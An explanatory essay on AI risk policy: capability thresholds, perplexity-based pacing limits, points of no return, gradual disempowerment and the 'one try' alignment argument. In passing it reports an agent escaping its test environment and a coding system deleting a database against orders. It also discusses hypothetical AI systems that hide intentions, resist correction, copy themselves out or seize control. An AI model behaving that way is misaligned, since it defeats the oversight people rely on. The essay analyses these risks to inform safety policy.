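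Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to hold back its models if its safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. The new policy dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also reported that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, because tests could show that a model was near a threshold but not whether it had crossed it. Chris Painter of METR feared that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that would raise an alarm.

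A unilateral pause may achieve little, and the tests are inconclusive. But a tripwire, like a deadline, is most useful when the change is gradual and no single step seems decisive.

### Having an ability and not being able to rule it out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. It said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, as it had for previous models, although it had not concluded that Opus 4 had done so. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. That was a worrying improvement, but the trial tested written plans, not whether people could carry them out. Anthropic added filters to block dangerous conversations and tightened security around the model's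 weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A limit can apply when a model is shown to have a dangerous ability, or whenever that ability can't be ruled out. These two rules put the burden of proof on different people. Suppose a model is dangerous at a true score of 100, and the test has a typical error of 10 points. A company that adds safeguards only when it is 95 per cent sure the model is dangerous will wait for a measured score of about 116. A company that adds them unless it is 95 per cent sure the model is safe will do so at about 84. At any score in between, the second company adds safeguards and the first releases the model without them, even though they agree about the evidence.

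If the typical error is 20 points, the two scores are 133 and 67. A worse test therefore makes the cautious company act earlier and the other company act later. So a company that waits for proof benefits from a poor test, while a company that has to rule out danger has a reason to pay for a better one.

The cautious standard stops distinguishing between models if tests become too easy or too unreliable to show what a model can't do. Nobody can then rule out any ability, and every new model needs the same precautions whether or not it is more dangerous than the last. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in 2025 that evaluations were not on track to fill the role that such commitments gave them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting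 harder to measure. A company that says it cannot rule out an ability should therefore name the test result that would let it do so, because otherwise its statement is compatible with any score.

### How much room to leave

In that example everyone knew that the dangerous score was 100. In practice this would be an estimate too. Suppose the possible values follow a bell curve centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 20. There is then a 5 per cent chance that the dangerous score is more than 1.645 standard deviations below 100, so someone willing to accept that chance should set the limit at 100 − 1.645 × 20, or about 67.

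Safeguards also take time to build. If they take three months and scores rise by 4 points a month, the best model will gain 12 points before they are ready, so work on them has to start at 55. In general,

starting score = estimate − z × standard deviation − monthly growth × months needed

where z is 1.645 for a tolerance of 5 per cent, 2.33 for 1 per cent and 1.28 for 10 per cent. The table changes one input at a time.

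| Change | Limit | Score at which work must start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 55 |
| Tolerance of 1% | 53 | 41 |
| Tolerance of 10% | 74 | 62 |
| Standard deviation of 10 | 84 | 72 |
| Standard deviation of 30 | 51 | 39 |
| Estimated dangerous level of 110 | 77 | 65 |
| Growth of 8 points a month | 67 | 43 |
| Safeguards take six months | 67 | 43 |

Halving the uncertainty raises the starting score by 16 points, as much as four months of progress at the original rate. Research into where the danger begins can therefore give a company more room than building safeguards a month faster. But a company can also get the same 16 points just by claiming to be more certain, so it should publish the standard deviation, and the evidence for it, before its models come near the limit.

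The growth rate can also be wrong. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Individual models can still jump ahead. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the 2026 arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, when progress took about a quarter of the usual time. If growth in the example quadrupled to 16 points a month, a company that started work at 55 would pass the limit of 67 in about three weeks, with more than two months of work still to do.

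The calculation can also be used to set a limit on pace. If the best model already scores 61 and safeguards still need three months, the company must keep the rise in scores to 2 points a month or less to stay within the capability limit. If scores are rising faster than that, it has to finish the safeguards sooner or slow down.

The 5 per cent is the chance that the dangerous level lies below the limit. The chance of a disaster also depends on what people do with the model and how well the safeguards work. The calculation assumes that there is a single dangerous level. If harm instead rises smoothly with the score, people have to decide how much harm to accept before they can use the formula.

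### Perplexity as a speed limit

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent AI systems from taking over their own improvement entirely, and such a law needs a way to measure speed.

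On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a limit based on perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies compare their models by this measure. A language model gives a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that might come next in a text. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that researchers track during pretraining. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

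Perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining that computing power can miss, since a more efficient method may need fewer operations but still lowers perplexity. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better measure than computing power alone for this reason. A limit on perplexity would also work the same way whether people or AI systems found the more efficient method.

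On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should have to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not give its value, say who would check compliance or set a penalty for crossing it.

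Pachocki gave one range, in a forecast quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what those capabilities will be. He does not offer this range as the limit, and the forecast is hard to test because almost any impressive new ability could count as transformative.

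The published record gives mixed support to perplexity as a proxy. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, but their perplexity differed little. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. o3 has a similar score on Epoch AI's index. At that index's recent rate, a gain of 22 points is about 19 months of progress, none of which a limit on perplexity would have detected.

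Perplexity has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text that the models had not seen in training.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company's software divides the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.77. If the other company's software divides it into 160, its loss per token is 0.63, and a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second company. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a naive comparison would make its models look closer to any limit. An auditor could avoid this problem by testing every model on the same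 text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he objects to using loss alone as a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and a company could manipulate it. He argues that a limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also keep looking for better training methods to use once the limit was lifted.

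Forecasters at the AI Futures Project share most of these worries but still support the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the stock of unused discoveries an overhang. A company could use them all at once if it broke the limit or the limit failed, and quickly make up most of the lost ground. But they argue that the delay would be worthwhile unless the later burst of progress did more harm than the delay had prevented. They add that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang.

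A limit on perplexity can still help if it is incomplete, but it may have a more serious weakness. Its proponents think that current pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on perplexity alone would not stop the acceleration it is meant to prevent.

One alternative is to limit the work of making AI models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and use a smaller share of it for this work. In their example, the share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Deciding which work counts is difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't avoid by describing their projects differently, and would rather count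 some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

Another question is who should set the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and observes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. Although this doesn't show that a proposed limit is wrong, it is a reason to have someone outside the industry set the limit and check the results.

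### How limits fail

A limit can stop working even if everyone obeys it. If the proxy stops tracking the danger, serious incidents and record test results start to come from models the limit permits. The Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations are an example. To detect this, someone has to keep testing at least a sample of the models that the rules do not cover.

Developers may also optimise for the proxy. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to text that does occur, its perplexity is infinite and it appears to be far from the limit, though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this easily, but a company could make subtler changes to its training data or its tokens. A growing gap between the proxy and other measures of the same ability would be a warning sign. If a model gets much better at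 mathematics and programming while its perplexity stays the same, the limit no longer tracks the danger, either because the developer has manipulated the measure or because the progress comes from something perplexity doesn't capture.

Companies sometimes change a threshold when they reach it. The timing can suggest bad faith but doesn't prove it, because companies also learn most about a threshold when they get close to it. Anthropic's new recommendation on computing power would make the rules stricter, while its February policy loosened its own commitments. Readers can ask whether Anthropic had said in advance what evidence would justify either change. Altman and Brockman expect their limits to loosen as safety improves. That would be reasonable if they first wrote down the improvement required, but without such a condition any limit could be loosened as soon as it became inconvenient.

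Finally, a company may cross a limit and carry on as before. This is easy to miss when the company only promised to "strengthen safeguards", because almost any activity would count. Readers can check by comparing what the company promised to do, and by when, with what it did. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its test environment. The pause shows that a company can act even when doing so sets back its own work, but it followed an incident, and no published limit required it.

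### The case for a crude line

Replacing fixed numbers with expert judgement about each model might avoid these failures, but outsiders would find the judgement harder to check. When Claude Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend, it raised the question of whether AI systems had begun to speed up their own development. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public. The explanation may well be correct, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

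Outside experts can help only to a limited extent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. Even after seeing the evidence, researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to interpret it.

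The total number of operations used to train a model leaves less room for dispute. An auditor can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, and a company that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations cannot argue for an interpretation under which it used fewer. Larsen and colleagues make a similar point about perplexity, which they think is easier to manipulate than it first appears but harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Competitors can also hold back together more easily when the limit is a number everyone can check.

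Whether the crudeness of a compute threshold matters depends on what crossing it triggers. Suppose that examining a model costs £1 million and missing a dangerous one costs £100 million. The examination is worth paying for whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, so the threshold is good enough even if many of the models above it are harmless. If crossing it led to a ban that cost £50 million, the chance of danger would have to be above 50 per cent, and the number of operations used in training could rarely justify that much confidence on its own.

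The European law fits this reasoning fairly well, because crossing its compute threshold leads to testing and reporting, and the Commission can also apply these requirements to a model below the threshold if it is concerned about it. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's actual abilities and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of the training run. Regulators can use the number of training operations to choose which models to examine, then use what they find to decide what the developers must do next.

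## Saying when it becomes too late to act

A limit on AI is useful only while someone can still enforce it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should plan around the day they lose the ability to reduce it. He called that day the point of no return and thought it might come years before any AI system took political control of the world.

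Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave three examples of how it could become too late to prevent an AI takeover before one happens. In the first, a superhuman AI system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals people intend, and competitors will release their own versions before anyone can convince them of the danger. In the second, weaker systems earn so much money throughout the economy that slowing them down has become politically impossible. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so partisan that nobody in power takes the risk seriously.

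Someone who expects the point of no return in five years should not spend six years on a doctorate before starting to help. A government should not wait for an economic boom before acting. Kokotajlo argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could well come before the world economy starts to grow noticeably faster.

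### The ball and the net

A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of interventions. If a 1 kg ball is falling, for example, the moment when it becomes impossible to stop it from hitting the ground depends on how someone would try to stop it.

Suppose they have a net that breaks if the ball's momentum, its mass times its speed, exceeds 20 kg·m/s. The ball's speed increases by 9.8 metres per second every second, so this net can't catch it after 2.0 seconds. A net that holds 30 kg·m/s can catch it until 3.1 seconds. If the ball falls from 100 metres, it lands after 4.5 seconds with a momentum of about 44 kg·m/s, so a net that holds 45 would work at any moment before it lands. The ball falls the same way each time, so the time at which it becomes too late to catch it differs only because the nets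 differ in strength.

The critic pointed out that nobody can therefore use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy. Similarly, the claim that AI regulation will be too late after 2028 cannot show which regulation is worth preparing, because stronger regulatory powers might still work in 2029.

The time it takes to unfold the net also matters. If the weaker net takes 1.5 seconds, someone has to start unfolding it within about half a second of the drop.

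Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return depends on who is acting, and replied that the post had said so. This is fair, since the post's opening lines refer to the day "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to make much difference. But the post does not say which actions count as available to those people, which matters just as much. Another commenter pointed out that if any physically possible action counts, it is almost never too late, because someone "could" always sit down and type out the program for a safe superintelligence.

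### Whether influence ends on a date

The critic also doubted that influence over the future ends at any identifiable time, and argued that someone pessimistic about AI should think most of that influence is already lost. On this view, some was lost when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on alignment.

Kokotajlo had allowed for a gradual loss of influence in the original post, and the later essay on GDP describes a long decline as more likely than a loss on a single day. He also told the critic that he was measuring the loss from the influence people have now, so past losses don't count, and the point of no return comes when most of the remaining influence is gone.

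The date when it becomes too late to act can depend heavily on how "too late" is defined. Suppose the share of the risk that people can still remove falls by 20 per cent a year. After n years, 0.8ⁿ of that share remains, so about half is gone after 3 years and about nine tenths after 10. Nothing special happens in either year. If one person says "too late" when half is gone and another when nine tenths is gone, their dates will be seven years apart even though they agree on all the facts.

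Another problem with measuring from the present is that the point of no return can keep moving later. Someone who applied the nine-tenths rule to this curve in 2020 would have put it in 2030. In 2026, the same person using the same rule and curve would put it in 2036. On this curve it is always ten years away, so a claim about it has to state the starting year as well as the cut-off.

If influence instead ended abruptly, for example when an AI system copied itself to computers that nobody could find, good estimates made in different years should converge on roughly the same date. If the estimates keep getting later, the loss may be gradual, or the forecasters may have expected AI to progress too fast.

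The shape of the curve also affects how urgent it is to act. With a true deadline, waiting does no harm until the last day. On the declining curve, the share of the risk that people can still remove falls by 20 percentage points in the first year of waiting and by less than 3 in the tenth. "We have ten years" would be bad advice in that case, even if the person giving it had correctly calculated that nine tenths of the removable risk would be beyond reach by then.

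### A latest starting date for the climate

Aengenheyster and colleagues derived their deadline of 2035 for acting to keep warming below 2 °C from explicit assumptions. They fitted a simple model that includes random variation to the results of a large set of detailed climate models. In their main scenario, emissions grow by 1 per cent a year until governments act. The share of renewable energy, which was 14 per cent in 2015, then rises by 2 percentage points a year, and carbon capture expands at the same rate, until emissions reach zero.

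Researchers ran the model many times for each year in which governments might start the transition, and counted how often warming in 2100 stayed below 2 °C. They required a 67 per cent chance of success, and 2035 was the first starting year that fell short. The transition takes 43 years at the assumed pace, so governments that started in 2035 would finish in 2078.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

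| Change | Point of no return |
|---|---|
| None | 2035 |
| Required chance of success of 50% | 2040 |
| Required chance of success of 90% | 2026 |
| Required chance of success of 95% | 2022 |
| Renewable share rises by 5 points a year | 2045 |
| Emissions stop at once when governments act | 2051 |
| Substantial removal of carbon dioxide from the air | 2042 |
| Limit of 1.5 °C | 2018 |

The chance of success falls gradually as governments wait, from 95 per cent around 2022 to about half in 2040. This date is therefore also a cut-off on a smooth curve, but the researchers state the cut-off, so a reader who would accept a different risk can look up a different date. On these figures, the deadline for a 90 per cent chance of success passed in 2026.

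The date depends more on such choices than on the physics. Raising the required chance from 67 to 95 per cent brings it forward by 13 years, and tightening the limit to 1.5 °C by 17. Modest changes to the model's physical parameters usually move it by four years or less, and by eight at most. Measuring warming from the eighteenth century instead of the late nineteenth adds 0.13 °C to the warming so far, which moves one of the dates for the 1.5 °C limit from 2022 to 2016.

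Aengenheyster and colleagues warn that their dates may be a little too late, because their analysis accounts only roughly for greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide and allows the temperature to exceed the limit before 2100 as long as it is below the limit in 2100.

### The same calculation for AI

A claim that it will soon be too late to act on AI has to state the outcome, who would act and by what means, how long those means take, and what chance of failure is acceptable. Suppose a government wants every large data centre to have a tested way to cut off an AI system that is out of control. The equipment has to be ready before AI systems can copy themselves to other computers without permission. Passing a law takes 12 months and installing the equipment takes another 18. Forecasters expect AI systems to gain this ability between 24 and 60 months from now, with every month equally likely.

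If the government starts today, the equipment will be ready in month 30, and there is an 83 per cent chance that this is early enough. A government that would accept a 67 per cent chance can wait another six months, but one that wants 90 per cent should have started more than two months ago. If an emergency law could cut the total time to 15 months, the government that wants 90 per cent could wait about a year. A company that could equip its own data centres in six months could wait almost 22 months, but it would protect only those data centres.

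"It is already too late" and "there is a year left" can both be correct given the same forecast, if the speakers accept different levels of risk or disagree about how fast a government can move. A listener who hears only the dates would wrongly think they disagree about AI.

The forecast is the weakest part of any such calculation. Aengenheyster and colleagues could check their simple model against many detailed ones, but nobody has a comparable model of when AI systems will gain a particular ability. Anyone who announces a date should therefore also publish the forecast and the time needed to act, so that others can recalculate the date when either changes.

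### Losing influence while the economy grows

Some warnings about AI describe a gradual loss of control, without an event such as a system copying itself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improved only step by step and no AI system tried to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do most of the work, this dependence weakens. Governments that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, whose taxes they don't need. Replacing police officers with machines would also remove people who might refuse an order.

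Losses in one area can cause losses in another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying against laws that would protect them. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people come to rely on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to measure:

- the share of national income that goes to AI, counted separately from labour and capital
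- the share of major business decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money they spend without supervision
- the share of widely consumed books, videos and other content that people mainly create
- the complexity of new laws, as a proxy for whether citizens can understand them.

These measures could show which way influence is moving, but they cannot yet show when it would be too late to recover it. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where any thresholds or tipping points lie, and how to distinguish AI that helps people do their work from AI that displaces them.

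More familiar measures, such as wages and national income, could be misleading. In one simplified model, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. National income could keep growing throughout. A government that waited for wages to fall before acting would have seen reassuring figures for years.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also form movements, fight over new technologies and change the rules, so a trend towards disempowerment might stop or reverse. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

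Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that AI weakens the usual means of resistance, because a strike achieves little when AI can do the strikers' work, and a government with good enough surveillance can stop a protest before it starts. They also think it is still possible to intervene. The two papers therefore differ mostly on whether opposition would grow before strikes and protests stopped working. History is good evidence that people will object but weaker evidence that they will succeed, because the workers who won past strikes were hard to replace.

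One way to test the claim that the loss is "effectively irreversible" would be to record how often organisations take back tasks they gave to AI, and how hard it is to do so. The claim would look weak if such reversals stayed common and easy as the use of AI spread, and stronger if they became rarer and harder.

### Degrees of losing control

"Loss of control" can refer to events of very different sizes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses it for the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses it only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". An AI coding system once deleted a company's database despite being told to change nothing, which arguably met the European definition but not the report's. So a prediction that people will lose control of AI by 2030 could already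 have come true or could be very unlikely to, depending on the definition.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, proposes three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is easy to contain and does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The deleted database counts only as a deviation.

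A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios for loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of those were bounded, and the other four, all about extinction, were strict.

The report rates each scenario on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard the harm would be to interrupt. Persistence is closer to what people mean by a point of no return, but Stix and colleagues could not measure it separately, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both. On their chart, a disaster that ends in a day therefore looks the same as an equally expensive one that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect proxy. A more direct measure of persistence would be the time from a decision to stop the harm until it stops.

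Economic damage would also be the wrong measure for gradual disempowerment, because the economy could grow while people lost their influence over it. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their study, but they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" with no clear moment when it happens.

Stix and colleagues' advice on prevention points to something easier to measure, the permissions AI systems have. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. An organisation could count how many of its AI systems can spend money, change software or operate equipment without a person's approval. A rising count could show that the organisation was becoming more vulnerable before any harm occurred, though it would not give a date when it becomes too late to act.

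### Impossible, expensive or unlikely to undo

People call a change irreversible for different reasons, and each needs different evidence. Human extinction is irreversible in principle, because nobody would be left to undo it. Some people think failure in the decisive attempt to align a superintelligence would be similar, because nobody would be able to try again. Anyone who makes such a claim has to show that no available means of reversing the change would work, and a single workable one would refute it.

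Other changes are hard but possible to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that control can become difficult long before AI becomes impossible to shut down. To keep control, people have to be able to see what AI systems are doing and trace the source of a problem. Someone also needs the authority to intervene and a way to do it that keeps essential services running.

Taking a task back from AI can become harder over time. A hospital that has just handed its scheduling to an AI system could probably return to the old method within days. Ten years later, when the experienced staff have retired and nobody has trained replacements, it might need months. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills as soon as they think AI will take over the work, so the difficulty could start to grow even before AI does the job. The hospital can find out how much harder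 going back has become by switching the system off for a day.

A change can also last because the people who could easily undo it don't want to. Kokotajlo's examples of profitable AI systems and partisan debate are mostly of this kind. Evidence that a change will last for this reason has to come from politics, such as who benefits from it and whether governments have reversed similar changes. Claims of this kind are the easiest to get wrong, because an election or a disaster can quickly change what governments are willing to do.

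The climate dates show how much these meanings can differ. Suppose emissions keep growing until 2040, and a government leader then says it is too late to have a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. The leader would be right if countries could raise renewable energy's share by only 2 percentage points a year, but wrong if they were able and willing to stop all emissions at once, because they would still have about ten years to do so.

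## Judging the claim that superintelligence allows only one try

The best-known claim that nobody could undo a failure with AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that humanity will get only one try at aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. Aligning it means making it pursue the goals people intend. If that try fails, they say, everyone dies and nobody learns from the mistake.

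### The argument in five steps

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, divides the future into two periods. "Before" is the time when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" is the time when they could kill everyone if they preferred to. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Before AI systems reach some level of power, people can correct a misaligned one.
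2. After that, a misaligned system could kill everyone, so a failure is fatal.
3. People can safely test their alignment methods only Before.
4. Conditions After differ from conditions Before in ways that affect whether the methods work.
5. So the methods have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tested them.

The first two premises amount to the claim that a system threshold exists. The control variable is the power of AI systems relative to humanity, and the response is whether people can recover when alignment fails. The third premise is about what people can observe, and the fourth is about how AI systems behave beyond the threshold, which nobody can observe in advance.

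The conclusion is weaker than the book's title, because untested methods might still work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that someone who sips from a new bottle of water also gets only one try at not being poisoned, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in similar enough conditions. To conclude that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that the methods will probably fail.

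*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not always clear about which techniques its claim covers. Buck Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, objects that the text often limits the claim to techniques like today's, while the title has no such limit. The limited claim allows that better techniques might succeed.

### Whether the argument needs a sudden leap

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argues that its case depends on AI leaping suddenly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, she writes, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study and the first one too powerful to correct.

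In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, replies to Collier with the example of an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Much of what engineers already know about spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid. Harms argues that gradual progress in AI would similarly provide valuable practice on easier, related problems, but not a second try at the hard one.

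Harms is right that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump. The control variable can change smoothly and still pass a point beyond which a mistake is fatal. If someone who can't swim walks into the sea down a gentle slope, each step takes them only a centimetre deeper, but at some depth they can no longer keep their head above water.

But gradual progress makes the practice more useful. Jan Kulveit observes in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) that if progress is continuous, there will be intermediate systems, such as ones that try to deceive people but are bad at it. Researchers could catch and study these. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but denies that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He complains in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims.

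People get more practice the longer the in-between systems remain the most capable ones. Christiano has long been a leading defender of gradual progress, but according to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now thinks a slow transition is only 40 per cent likely. By "slow" he means that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The comment is second-hand evidence of his view, but it shows that someone can accept that AI improves continuously and still doubt that people will have much time to learn.

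### One system or many

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, rejects the idea that there will be a single system people have to get right. He expects many AI systems to take over more and more of the work of running the world, with no particular moment when control passes to them. He compares this to genetic engineering. If parents could have slightly more capable children in each generation, the engineered people might eventually hold most positions of power, but nobody would have created "the superhuman" who took over.

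On this view, no release has to be perfect, because developers can observe each release's failures and correct them in the next. Barnett's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious for hostile outbursts. Later chatbots rarely behave like that. He also thinks "first try" is a strange name for the last system people build before they lose control, since they would have built many others by then.

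Whether people could survive a failure matters more than whether the problem is called "only one try". If several generations of AI are powerful enough to take over, people have to succeed with every one. If there were 20 such generations, each with a 2 per cent chance of a fatal failure, the chance of surviving them all would be about 67 per cent. "Only one try" would then understate the difficulty, because one success would not end the danger.

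Barnett's objection is stronger against the assumption that one system could take over by itself than against the second premise, which is about people losing control. That could happen in other ways, and Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could disempower humanity.

| What would disempower people | How people could prevent it |
|---|---|
| One system acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
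| Several systems act together | Stop them from coordinating, and rely less on AI systems to restrain other AI systems |
| Several systems act separately within a short time | Hard to prevent, because they don't need to communicate |
| Several systems act separately over a long time | Notice and correct each failure before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid the first situation and should try to. But the obvious way to avoid it makes the second more likely. If only a superintelligent system can defend a computer network against a superintelligent hacker, the attackers and defenders together may be able to overpower everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about plans to have several superintelligences police one another. People could rehearse such a plan with weaker systems, but it would still have to work the first time the systems had enough power to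 kill everyone.

Separate failures are less dangerous when they are far apart in time. If one AI system escapes in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, but they may not have if the escapes are only days apart. A war could make many systems more likely to seize power at the same time, and so could seeing one system try.

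Barnett gives a good reason to doubt that one machine will decide everything, but he does not show that people could always recover if enough systems failed together. He also expects AI systems to gain a growing share of control, so his account may have a point of no return too, even if nobody could identify when it passed. To reject the second premise entirely, he would have to show that people could still take back control late in that process.

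### The mock dictator

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between Before and After with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose someone is thinking of making Bob dictator of their country and first tests him as mock dictator of their town. This is a poor test because the townspeople are watching, and if Bob abuses his mock power, they can beat him up and deny him the real job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

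Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, answers that there would be many Bobs, and their jobs would be real. Early Bobs would do interns' tasks that take minutes or hours. Later ones would do the work of junior and then senior employees, and manage teams of other Bobs. One might become the actual mayor of a town, then govern a province. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else.

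Barak considers it possible but highly unlikely that humanity will get only one try. He expects that if alignment is failing, people will see failures that grow in magnitude long before any AI system could kill everyone, so he thinks humanity will get many tries. He doesn't conclude that AI will be safe, because people might ignore the failures or explain them away, and so waste every try.

A series of real jobs is a better test of Bob than one mock dictatorship. As mayor, he can take real bribes, and voters can learn a lot from whether he does. But he knows that the national police can arrest him, and a dictator who controls the police doesn't have that worry. Bob's record as mayor is good evidence about how he would run the country if he is honest because he cares about the town, but poor evidence if he is honest because he thinks he would get caught. The record may look the same in both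 cases.

Researchers could try to trick an AI system into believing that it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only systems weak enough to be fooled. They add that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers could also examine the system's internal workings and try to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But that prediction would rely on a theory of how the system's mind works, and the theory would be untested on an AI that could actually take over. A more capable successor might also work differently inside.

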